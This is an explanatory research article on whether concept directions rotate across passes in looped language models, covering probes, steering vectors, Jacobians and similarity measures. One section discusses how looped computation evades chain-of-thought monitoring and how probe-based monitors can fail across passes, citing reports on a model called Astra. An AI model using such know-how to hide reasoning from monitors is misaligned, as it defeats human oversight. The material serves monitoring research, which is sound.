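# Representation drift and changes of basis in looped, weight-shared networks

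## Looped networks and feature directions

A looped network is a neural network that runs the same stack of layers several times over its own internal state before it gives an output. It is also called a weight-shared, weight-tied or recurrent-depth network. Most large language models are ordinary transformers, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) goes once through a long series of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer stores fewer layers and reuses them, so it does more computation per token for each weight it stores.

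Researchers often look for directions in a language model's internal state that represent concepts. Suppose they train a probe, a simple detector, to read from the state after pass 2 whether the user's request is harmful. It is reasonable to expect the same probe to work after pass 3, because both passes run the same layers, which read the same directions each time. This isn't guaranteed, though, because the layers can write a concept back in a different direction from the one they read it from. The concept's direction could stay the same, shift a little with every pass, or cycle through several directions and return to the first.

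### The loop

A transformer holds one vector for each token, and this vector is the state. It has 2,048 coordinates in Ouro and 5,280 in Huginn, two of the looped language models introduced below. A layer consists of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network (the MLP), which works on each token separately. Both use a residual connection, meaning that they add their result to the state instead of replacing it:

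x′ = x + Attention(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Most models also rescale the vector at one or more points (normalisation). Because each layer adds to this vector, a component that no layer changes survives to the end, apart from the rescaling. A concept in a residual network therefore keeps its direction unless some layer changes it.

The shared block is the set of layers whose weights the network reuses, and a pass is one run through the whole block. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls one execution of one layer a virtual layer, so 2 layers repeated 8 times give 16 virtual layers. The smaller Ouro model runs its 24 layers 4 times, giving 96 virtual layers. Two states in such a network can differ because they come from different layers of the block, or from the same layer in different passes. The probe question is about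 the second case.

Looped language models come in two kinds, for which Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, supply convenient names. In a carry loop the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and from then on exists only inside the state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

In a re-read loop the network supplies the prompt again at every pass:

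h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

Here e is an encoding of the prompt that a few unshared layers (the prelude) compute once. The state starts as random noise, and a few more unshared layers (the coda) turn the final state into an output. Feeding e back in is called input injection. One way, in Blayney and colleagues' notation, is to concatenate h(t) and e and multiply the result by a learned matrix that restores the original length. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter version that scales each coordinate of the state and adds a transformed copy of e. Either way, e and the injection weights are the same on every pass, so information about the prompt keeps entering along the same directions, which doesn't happen in a carry loop.

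Injection can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. Huang and colleagues trained matched models with 730 million stored parameters on 336 billion tokens each, all with an effective depth of 112 layers. Looping only the middle of the network, between a prelude and a coda, raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 from 20.8 to 32.8. Adding injection to that design raised the score on BBH-CoT, a reasoning test with worked examples in the prompt, from 48.3 to 54.9, but lowered the MATH500 score to 29.2.

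### Features, probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Most of this research assumes that many concepts are linear features. Each of these concepts has a direction u in the space of states and is present to the degree that the state extends along u. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction mediates refusal of harmful requests in models without a loop. Some concepts may not be linear features.

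A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the state h plus a constant, and outputs yes when the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples. Blayney and colleagues trained probes at every virtual layer to map the state to the answer of a multiple-choice question. Such probes locate the layers where the answer is readable, but each has its own weights, so they could all succeed even if the direction differed at every pass. Testing for a constant direction requires fitting a probe at one pass and using it, unchanged, at another (cross-pass transfer).

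A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to the state while the model runs, h → h + c·v, to push the output towards some behaviour. v is often the average state on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. In a looped network, the edited state goes through all the remaining passes, and the researcher also has to choose whether to add v once or on every pass.

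Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled data. An encoder turns the state h into a long list of numbers, f = ReLU(W·h + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then approximately rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ D·f + c. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number or size of the non-zero entries in f, so only a few directions are active for any one token. Researchers inspect these directions to see what concept each one tracks. The learned directions depend on the training states, so an autoencoder trained only on states from pass 2 has not been fitted to those from pass 3.

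### The models

Reusing one block across depth goes back to the Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues (2018). Deep equilibrium networks, from Bai and colleagues (2019), solve directly for a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged, instead of running a set number of passes. More recent language models include Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from Geiping and colleagues, and the Ouro family from Zhu and colleagues. McLeish and colleagues retrofitted ordinary transformers that were already trained, including Llama and OLMo-2, by turning their middle layers into a loop. Parcae, by Prairie and colleagues, is a re-read design built mainly for stability.

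The layer and pass counts for the language models below come from Olszowiec and colleagues, and the normalisation entries for the same models come from Blayney and colleagues.

| Model | Layers in shared block | Passes in training | Input injection | Normalises the running state | Loss on intermediate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (2018) | 1 | fixed number, or learned halting for each token | no, but adds position and pass-number signals on every pass | yes | no |
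| Deep equilibrium networks (2019) | usually 1 | no set number; a solver looks for the fixed point | yes | yes, in the transformer version | no |
| Huginn 3.5B | 4 | random, mean 32 | yes | yes | no |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 in its OLMo-2 sibling | random, mean 16 in its OLMo-2 sibling | yes | no | no |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | random, mean 8 | yes | no | no |

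The last column is relevant to the probe question. Ouro's training loss includes the prediction after each of its four passes, and one output matrix decodes all four. This encourages the model to keep whatever determines the next token in the same directions at the end of every pass. The pressure is weaker in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted models, where the loss is computed only after the last pass. But training draws the number of passes at random, so the same coda has to decode the state after many different passes. In both cases the pressure applies at the end of the block and to features that affect the output soon. It doesn't constrain concepts that the model uses only inside the loop. The Universal Transformer is unusual because its pass-number signal lets the same weights behave differently on different passes.

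Ouro and Huginn differ in nearly every column of the table, so comparing them cannot show which design choice is responsible for a given difference. According to Huang and colleagues, comparisons of the two families' mechanisms were still scarce in July 2026.

### Four things that can be mistaken for one another

When a probe works at pass 2 and fails at pass 3, it is tempting to conclude that the feature has rotated. Other explanations are available, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Take a concept that is either absent (y = 0) or present (y = 1), and write the state after pass t as

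h(t) = m(t) + y·u(t) + n(t)

where m(t) is the average state without the concept, u(t) is the shift that the concept produces, and n(t) is everything else that varies from token to token.

In the simplest case, only the average state moves. The average m(t) can move far between passes while the feature direction u(t) stays the same. This alone can break a probe, because its score includes the term w·m(t). If the average moves along w, every token's score shifts by the same amount, and the threshold ends up in the wrong place. Refitting only b fixes this.

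The reading direction w is the direction along which a probe can best read the concept. It changes if u(t) turns, but it can also change while u(t) stays fixed. If n(t) has the same covariance matrix Σ(t) whether or not the concept is present, the standard formula for the best linear classifier gives w proportional to Σ(t)⁻¹u(t). For example, if an unrelated feature starts to vary strongly at pass 3 along a direction neither parallel nor perpendicular to u, the best probe will generally tilt away from that feature's direction, even though u has not changed. The term "change of basis" makes sense only when many features move to new directions together.

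The causal direction is the one in which a small push to the state has the greatest effect on a given output, and it depends on how many passes remain. In a simple example, the state has two coordinates, each pass keeps the first and halves the second, and the output is their sum after the last pass. With no passes left, both coordinates count equally and the causal direction lies at 45 degrees to the first axis. With one pass left, a push on the second coordinate has half as much effect and the angle drops to about 27 degrees. With three left, it is about 7 degrees. A concept stored in the first coordinate has the same reading direction throughout. In general, g(t) = J(t)ᵀg(t+1), where g(t) is the causal direction after pass t (strictly, the gradient of the output) and J(t) is the loop Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the state before the next pass to the resulting change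 after it. A steering vector may therefore become less effective from one pass to another while a probe for the same concept still works.

Finally, the measuring tool can produce artefacts. Blayney and colleagues looped randomly initialised 12-layer models. In the version that normalises only the input to each sublayer and has no input injection, the state had a high cosine similarity to its late-pass value, which made it look settled although it was growing without limit. Each new addition was too small relative to the state to alter its angle. Results from the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate state with the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, can also be hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that such readouts of Huginn oscillate and depend on the layer. This could be because features change direction within the block, or because the output matrix is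 applied to layers that never had to produce states for it to decode. Olszowiec and colleagues avoid this problem by reading only at the end of each pass and through the model's own output path, so they do not examine the layers in the middle of the block.

### Monitoring, and the case of Astra

Much of the interest in these questions comes from AI safety. A model can do only so much computation in a single step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, so for hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in. People can monitor this written chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that in an ordinary transformer, long serial reasoning has to pass through the text. Looping weakens this constraint. At 32 passes, Huginn executes 132 layers per token from only 8 stored ones, and none of that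 computation appears in writing, so anyone who wants to monitor it has to read the states. One probe can cover every pass if features keep their directions. Otherwise, a monitor needs a probe for each pass or a known map between passes, and a model that sets its own number of passes may run to one for which nobody has fitted either.

Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight current open looped models. In six of them, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first pass through the loop. In Huginn, 33 per cent did. Later passes may still do other computation, but this is evidence against long hidden deliberation over each token in most of these models.

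Interest grew sharply in September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, wrote that the technique covers part of the architecture. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

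Pachocki also said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This caps the total depth but doesn't specify how many layers loop or how often. The only hint about the type of loop is second-hand. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong forum post, relays The Information's claim that the approach resembles that of Geiping and colleagues, which would make Astra a re-read loop like Huginn.

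OpenAI's safety overview for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that it is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop is not clearly the cause, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. He promised more detail on Astra's design, but news coverage up to early December 2026 points to no published specification of its shared block, number of passes or input injection. The models open to outside study are far smaller, mostly between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well findings about their feature directions would transfer to a frontier model that loops only part of its depth.

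## When a shared block can rotate its features, and how rotation would be detected

When a layer writes a feature to a direction, some later layer has to read it from that direction. In an ordinary transformer, the later layer has its own weights, which training can fit to the new direction. In a looped network, every pass reads with the same weights, which rules out many of the rotations that an ordinary transformer could make.

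### Rotation with separate weights

A rotation is a matrix Q that changes directions but keeps all lengths and angles, so that QᵀQ = I. One attention or MLP step has the form

h′ = h + W_out σ(W_in N(h))

where N is the normalisation, W_in reads from the state, σ is the nonlinear part and W_out writes the result back. Now replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out in every layer, rotate the token embeddings by Q, and let the output matrix undo the rotation. Every state becomes Qh, yet the outputs stay the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for networks with RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it treats one direction (all coordinates equal) differently from the others. Engineers can move this subtraction, and the learned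 gain on each coordinate, into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also explains.

A single rotation of the whole network only relabels the axes, and this is also true in a looped network. A rotation between one layer and the next is harder, even with separate weights, because the residual connection copies the old state into the new one along the old directions. Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the residual path to convert between axes when they gave each block its own set. Ordinary transformers have no such matrix.

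An ordinary transformer can still move a feature by overwriting it. For example, layer 10 can read the feature along direction u, subtract it, and write it along direction v. Layers 11 and up can then learn to read the feature along v, while layers 1 to 9 keep reading it along u.

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how far directions change in ordinary models. It repeats layers of trained models without retraining them, and averages the state before a group of layers with the state after it. This averaging makes sense only if the two states use mostly the same directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four middle layers raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers share most of their directions. Repeating all 28 layers lowered the score by 27.73 points, but this drop is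 harder to interpret because the first and last layers also do specialised work on embeddings and predictions.

### The condition for a shared block

Suppose that a looped network turns all its features by Q on every pass but otherwise performs the same computation each time. Let z(t) be the state described in axes that turn along with the features, and let G be the computation of one pass in those axes, so z(t+1) = G(z(t)). The actual state is h(t) = Q^t z(t), and substituting gives

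h(t+1) = Q^(t+1) G(Q^(−t) h(t))

With separate weights, the right-hand side could be a different function for each t. A shared block F has to be one function for all of them. Setting t = 0 gives F(h) = QG(h), and setting t = 1 gives F(h) = Q²G(Q⁻¹h). Equating the two and writing h = Qx leaves

G(Qx) = QG(x)

So F = QG, where G commutes with Q, meaning that rotating the state and then applying G gives the same result as applying G and then rotating. This condition is also sufficient, because every power of Q except one then cancels.

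Some computations, such as doubling a vector, commute with every rotation, but ReLU doesn't commute with a 90-degree turn. For example, turning (0, 1) counterclockwise gives (−1, 0), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the turn then gives (−1, 0).

The derivation compares what F does to the same state h on the first and second passes, but a real loop may never reach the same states on both. If second-pass states are recognisably different, for instance because they have larger norms, a nonlinear block could process them differently and so in effect track which pass it is on. The commutation condition therefore fully applies only where the states of different passes overlap.

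### Why the condition is hard to meet

The neurons in the MLP are one obstacle to rotating features. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes to the input of a fixed nonlinearity can be undone by a linear map applied to its output. For ReLU, these are the permutations of neurons combined with positive scalings, and for the sigmoid function only the permutations. They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming the input to one nonlinearity, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a permutation with scaling than after a random rotation.

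For a looped ReLU network, this means that rotating the state must be equivalent to reordering the neurons. If one neuron reads along w, another must read along Qw, a third along Q²w, and so on until the sequence returns to w, and their outputs must rotate in the same way. The simplest arrangement is groups of four matching neurons for a 90-degree rotation and groups of 36 for a 10-degree rotation. If the angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the sequence never returns to w, and no finite set of neurons reading the rotating plane can satisfy the condition exactly. A model could satisfy it approximately, but it would use many of its few stored neurons for copies.

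Attention adds a similar requirement. Ignoring position encodings, a head compares the states of tokens i and j by computing h_iᵀMh_j with a fixed matrix M. If both states are rotated by Q, the score stays the same only when QᵀMQ = M.

The output matrix U restricts rotation further. Ouro decodes the state after every pass with the same U, so for features that affect the next token, the rotation Q must satisfy UQ = U, which means it leaves every direction that affects the logits unchanged. U has one row per vocabulary token, usually far more rows than the state has coordinates, so almost no direction can rotate without changing the logits. Features can rotate with little effect only among directions that hardly affect the prediction. The coda imposes a weaker version of this restriction on Huginn and Parcae.

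Input injection also restricts rotation. Suppose each pass adds a fixed vector Be computed from the prompt, so that G(x, e) = G₀(x) + Be. Commutation now requires QBe = Be for every prompt, so the directions used for injection cannot rotate. Only features that the block itself computes remain free to rotate. If the state turned by 90 degrees per pass anyway, without shrinking, the copies of the prompt vector added on four successive passes would point in four different directions and cancel.

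*Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* (Keller, 2025) studies the reverse of this problem in networks that repeat over time instead of depth. The input moves and the memory stays still, so a moving spot leaves a trail in memory, whereas a stationary one would build up a single strong spot. Keller shifted the memory by a fixed amount at each time step and used weights that commute with the shift. This gives F = QG by construction, and it required a purpose-built architecture.

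### Turning a few directions

Exact commutation is a condition on the whole computation. A few directions can turn without it, and the loop Jacobian J shows which ones. J can have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs r·exp(±iθ), and each pair belongs to a plane in the state space. One pass turns a small change in that plane by the angle θ and multiplies its length by r. (In general the path is a stretched spiral. It is a circular one if the two axes of the plane are perpendicular and equally scaled.)

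Take r = 0.9 and θ = 90°, and follow a feature that starts in this plane:

| Passes | Remaining size | Cosine with original direction | A probe fitted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | works |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | performs at chance |
| 2 | 0.81 | −1 | gives reversed answers |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 | performs at chance |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 | works, on a weaker signal |

Ouro's full trained run is four passes, so comparing only the first and last states of such a run would miss the rotation completely. Because of the shrinking, only 19 per cent of the feature would be left after 16 passes. A negative real eigenvalue instead flips the feature's sign on every pass, so the probe's readings alternate between correct and reversed.

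Because of the residual connection, the layers must make a large update to rotate a component by a large angle in one pass. Without injection or normalisation of the running state, J equals the identity matrix plus whatever the layers add. To turn a component by 90 degrees and leave 90 per cent of its size, the layers must add a change 1.35 times as large as the component itself. If they change it by at most 10 per cent per pass, it can turn by at most 5.7 degrees per pass, or about 23 degrees over four passes. Slow turning is therefore much more plausible than a quick cycle in a carry loop with modest updates.

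In a re-read loop the starting point is different. Blayney and colleagues write the update as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R, where A is the part of the injection matrix that acts on the state and R collects the nonlinear terms. Without injection, A is the identity. With the usual random initialisation, A is a large random matrix whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle. The eigenvalues of such matrices spread over a disc and nearly all are complex, so training starts with planes that turn by every possible angle and shrink as they turn. (After training, the largest eigenvalue of A has a size of about 0.5 in the retrofitted models.)

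But a complex eigenvalue doesn't imply that features keep circling. In the same plane, with r = 0.9 and θ = 90°, suppose the state starts at zero and each pass injects the same prompt vector. The direction of the state relative to that vector is 0°, 42°, 78°, 42° and 11° after the first five passes. These swings shrink over later passes, and the state settles at 42°. Lasting rotation requires an orbit, because if the state settles for every prompt, the average difference between prompts with and without a concept settles too, and u(t) stops turning.

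### Reading directions and causal directions

Even when a reading direction stays fixed, the causal direction can change with the number of passes left. To first order, adding a small vector v to the state after pass t has the same effect on the output as adding J(t)v after the next pass, where J(t) is the Jacobian of that next pass. The causal direction g(t), which is the gradient of the output with respect to the state after pass t, therefore satisfies g(t) = J(t)ᵀg(t+1).

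If J is a pure rotation, features and causal directions turn together and keep the same angle to each other. The angle can change when J mixes or stretches directions. Suppose each pass adds half of the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged, and the output is the first coordinate after the last pass. Ordinary prompts leave the second coordinate at zero, and the first coordinate encodes the concept, so the concept's reading direction is the first axis on every pass. The causal direction is also the first axis when no passes are left, but it is 27 degrees away with one pass left, 45 degrees with two and 63 degrees with four, because each remaining pass adds half of any push on the second coordinate to the output. Steering along the concept works equally well on every pass, but while passes remain, a push of the same size along the causal direction changes the output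 more.

Wang and Reid (2026) measured this dependence in real models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They computed the Jacobian from each virtual layer to a chosen later state and averaged it over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of 128 tokens. Multiplying a token's row in the output matrix by the transposed average estimates the causal direction for that token.

In Ouro 2.6B, which has 192 virtual layers, the average Jacobians were first measured relative to the final state. Their cosine similarity was 0.989 for adjacent virtual layers, 0.804 for layers 48 apart (one full pass), and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. Two executions of the same layer were no more alike than other pairs (0.676 against 0.711). A virtual layer's effect on the final output depended on how much computation remained, and sharing weights made no visible difference.

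Wang and Reid then measured each layer relative to the end of its own pass. In Ouro, matching layers from different passes now had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs. Between passes 3 and 4, the similarity was 0.988. In Huginn, the Jacobians leading up to pass 8 and pass 12 had a similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when they were misaligned by one pass. The block therefore does nearly the same thing on these passes, but the effect of a given perturbation depends strongly on how many passes remain.

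The long-range numbers probably exaggerate the change. Jacobians from different prompts point in increasingly different directions as the distance grows, so they partly cancel in the average. Beyond one pass of Ouro, the size of the average was 0.13 to 0.3, compared with 1.24 one layer before the target. For the same reason, multiplying the average Jacobians of successive passes can give the wrong result, even though the chain rule makes the product exact for any single prompt. In Ouro the product closely matched the directly measured average (0.94 to 1.00), but in Huginn the match was 0.25 to 0.84. Finding Huginn's causal directions several passes ahead therefore requires measuring them end to end.

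### Telling the block which pass it is on

The commutation condition assumes that the block is the same function on every pass. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws et al., 2018), for example, relaxes this assumption by adding P(t) to the shared layer's input h, where P(t) contains sines and cosines of the pass number t and of the token's position. The fastest coordinates of P(t) complete a cycle in about six passes, and the slowest barely change.

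Adding P(t) shifts the average state without directly rotating any feature. But the shift can move some neurons above their threshold and others below it, so the same weights can compute a different function on each pass. For example, a neuron that reads u could be active on odd passes and one that reads v on even passes. With enough neurons, the model could follow a changing set of directions without any symmetry.

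Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, give the block stronger control. Their starting point is a limitation they found in ordinary looped feedforward layers. When such a layer has to produce a list of target vectors, one per pass, their construction has an error that can be as large as the jump between successive targets. Multiplying the layer's output by a vector that depends on the pass removes the error entirely. In their full model, a small network turns the pass number into the scales γ(t) and the normalisation gains α(t):

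x′ = x + γ₁(t) ⊙ Attention(N(x, t)), then x″ = x′ + γ₂(t) ⊙ MLP(N(x′, t))

Here ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and N divides by the root-mean-square size and then multiplies by α(t). At 100 passes, this raised accuracy on computing the edit distance between sequences of length 60 from 47.7 to 88.3 per cent. At 24 passes, it lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText-103 from 20.6 to 19.6. At 12 passes, it reduced the error in learning decision-tree functions from examples in the prompt from 0.014 to 0.0017. But on Sudoku with 16 passes, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 62.0 per cent.

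Scaling coordinates can change a feature's direction by strengthening what a layer writes to some coordinates and suppressing the rest, but it is not a rotation because it cannot move a value from one coordinate to another. The performance gains show that treating passes differently helps. They are not evidence that features change direction, because the experiments measured only task scores.

### A loop with rotation built in

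Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) built a rotation into the loop itself in *Rotate the Loop*. They started from Parcae, which multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own learned factor between 0 and 1 before every pass. This keeps the loop stable, but because the factors differ, repeated passes change the state's direction. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a vector that starts at 45 degrees to the first axis is about 5 degrees from it after four passes. Zemtsov and colleagues prove that repeating a map of this kind turns almost every vector towards the directions that shrink most slowly, so information written at different times becomes hard to tell apart. They also prove that a linear map preserves all angles only if it is a rotation times a single scale, M = cQ.

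The replacement pairs up the coordinates and rotates each pair by its own learned angle. It also divides the coordinates into groups, each with its own scale, because a single scale would make the entire state fade at the same rate. The eigenvalues are c·exp(±iθ), with c shared within a group and θ free for each pair. The shared block receives the rotated state and the injected prompt. If the block doesn't change a piece of information after writing it, the angle that information has rotated through indicates how many passes ago the block wrote it.

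The main test was state tracking, in which the model reads 128 rearrangements of five objects and has to give their combined result. The rearrangements came either from S5 (all possible rearrangements) or from A5 (only those made of an even number of swaps). At 32 passes, over 10 training runs, two rotating groups raised accuracy from 0.692 to 0.894 on A5 and from 0.531 to 0.808 on S5. At 48 passes, more than in training, accuracy on A5 was 0.771 without the rotating groups and 0.926 with them.

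Rotation explains only part of this. On A5, sharing the scales within two groups without rotation gave 0.810, a gain of 0.118. Rotation with a separate scale for every pair gained 0.049, which is smaller than the baseline's standard error of 0.097. Models with four or eight rotating groups scored below the baseline. Combining rotation with two shared scales worked best, but how much rotation itself contributed is uncertain.

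The language models in the paper have 60, 140 and 370 million parameters. With one pass, the rotating and original versions performed about equally. With 48 passes, the rotating versions had about 17 per cent lower perplexity and about 20 per cent higher scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Zemtsov and colleagues trained each size only once per method. Their main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of rotation from the effect of shared scales.

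The design also doesn't show whether concepts rotate in the trained model. The map between passes was confirmed to preserve angles to within rounding error, but this follows from how it was built. The nonlinear block comes afterwards and can rewrite a feature in its old direction on every pass. Because the map's angles are known, rotation can be tested by turning a probe by the same angles and checking whether it works better on the next pass than the unturned probe.

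A smaller comparison on A5 with 16 passes fits the earlier argument about fixed neurons. Rotations within fixed pairs of coordinates scored 0.721, while two ways of learning a general rotation scored 0.552 and 0.274. The original version scored 0.408. The choice of axes evidently affects training, even though all axes are in principle equivalent to RMSNorm.

### How to detect a rotation

Some of the most common measures for comparing the states of two passes give the same value whether or not the features have rotated. The table's entries for the last three measures apply when the researcher first subtracts the average state.

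| Measure | Every feature turns by 90° | Only the average state moves | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between states | falls | usually falls | large shared components and growing norms |
| Cosine between probe weights | about 0 | no change | noisy probes, changed background variation |
| Cross-pass transfer of a probe | chance | ranking unchanged, threshold wrong | changed background variation |
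| Procrustes distance | no change | no change | ignoring the fitted rotation |
| Linear regression between states | perfect fit | perfect fit | hides stretching as well as rotation |
| CKA | no change | no change | mistaking similar geometry for equal directions |

The cosine between successive states compares whole states, so it can miss a change in one feature. If a feature makes up 5 per cent of the state's length and turns by 90 degrees while everything else stays put, the cosine is still 0.9975. A growing norm can also make the states appear to converge when they haven't, as Blayney and colleagues found in loops without injection. For example, if every pass adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all earlier ones, the cosine between successive states is √(t/(t+1)). It rises from 0.71 after the first pass to 0.995 after the hundredth, although the state moves the same distance each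 time. Reporting the distance between states and their norms along with the cosine reveals this false convergence.

**The cosine between probe weights** is a more direct test, but it needs a baseline. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02 in 2,048 dimensions (1/√2048) and about ±0.014 in Huginn's 5,280 dimensions, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance. But if the probes effectively use only 50 dimensions, the chance level rises to about ±0.14, so probes trained on shuffled labels are a safer baseline.

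A low value is harder to interpret, and so is a low correlation between the scores that two probes give. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to rank candidate answers from the states of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model. On pass 4, the scores of probes trained on pass 1 had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.78 with the scores of probes trained on pass 4, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 for probes trained on pass 2 or 3. The lower correlations could come from a large rotation after the first pass, or from the concept being faint on pass 1, which would make the probe fitted there a noisy estimate of the concept's direction. When two probes have cosines a and b with the same true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about a·b. Probes with cosines of 0.5 and 0.95 would therefore have a cosine of about 0.48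 with each other even without rotation. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the data from one pass shows how large this effect is.

**Cross-pass transfer.** Testing every probe on every pass gives a table with the training pass on one axis and the test pass on the other. In the 90-degree example, the table would have diagonal stripes, because performance would go from good to chance to reversed, then back through chance to good, as the gap between the training and test passes grows. With gradual drift, performance would fall steadily as the gap grows. AUROC is the best score to use because a shifted threshold doesn't affect it. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards, which noise alone would rarely produce.

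Testing probe transfer in both directions also helps distinguish a noisy probe from a rotated feature. If the feature has rotated, a good probe trained on either pass should fail on the other. If the feature is only faint on the early pass, the early probe will do badly on the later pass, but the late probe will work on the early pass about as well as any probe can. Kirin found mostly the second pattern, which is evidence against a large rotation in that case.

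**CKA and linear regression.** Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether two sets of states have the same internal geometry, so that tokens close together in one are close together in the other. With the centred states of the same tokens as the columns of A and B, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) bases its linear version on

CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

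where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Replacing B with QB changes none of these quantities. A CKA of 1 between passes is thus compatible with fixed features and with features that have turned by any angle. Regression of one state on the other is more permissive still and, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, ignores every invertible linear map. These measures are useful for a different purpose. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) connects scores of this family to what linear decoders can recover when researchers fit a new one to each set of states. Someone who wants to reuse an old probe needs to know more than that.

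**Procrustes alignment** finds the rotation Q that brings the states of one pass as close as possible to those of another, then reports the remaining distance. As the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out, this distance is designed not to depend on rotation, so the useful output here is Q. If the states match much more closely with Q applied than without it, they have probably changed basis.

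A rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million free parameters, so it can fit noise unless the sample is large, and the comparison has to use held-out tokens. The alignment also follows the directions with the most variation and may miss a concept that contributes little of it. A stronger test uses probes that were not used to fit the rotation Q. If Q describes a real change of basis from pass 1 to pass 2, a probe w from pass 1 should work on pass 2 as Qw and, if the loop repeats the same rotation, on pass 3 as Q²w.

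## Do the states settle, circle or keep drifting?

A feature can keep rotating only if the states keep changing. In the re-read loops that researchers have measured, nearly every token's state settles, so large rotations of its features happen only in the early passes. A few tokens' states enter lasting orbits. In the smaller Ouro model, a carry loop, the states keep drifting.

### One fixed point for each layer

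A state that a full pass leaves unchanged can still move inside the block. Take a block of three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and suppose that

B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides of B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X gives B₁(B₃(B₂(Y))) = Y, so running layers 2, 3 and 1 in that order returns Y. Blayney and colleagues prove the general case by induction, for any number of layers and with or without input injection. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state follows the same closed path through the layers on every pass. The points on this path can be far apart, and a concept can have a different direction at each point.

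At any single layer, however, the concept's reading direction can no longer change. If every token has the same state at layer 3 on pass 21 as on pass 20, the two passes give identical training examples, so the same probe is best for both. In the earlier notation, m(t), u(t) and Σ(t) all stop changing.

In practice, states only come close to a fixed point, so faint features can still move somewhat. Suppose a concept accounts for 5 per cent of the state's length. If tokens with the concept still move by 1 per cent of the state's length per pass, while tokens without it have stopped, the concept's direction can tilt by up to about 12 degrees in one pass.

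When the state settles, attention settles too. Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes from one pass to the next by at most Bκ/√d times the change in its input, where B is an upper limit on the size of that input, κ is the size of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the attention head. Consistent with this, they found that each layer's attention pattern most resembles its own pattern on other passes, even in Ouro over eight passes, where the state had not settled.

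Even at a fixed point, the causal direction can differ between passes. The loop Jacobian J is the same on every pass there, so with k passes left, the causal direction is (Jᵀ)ᵏ times the causal direction at the end.

### Which models settle

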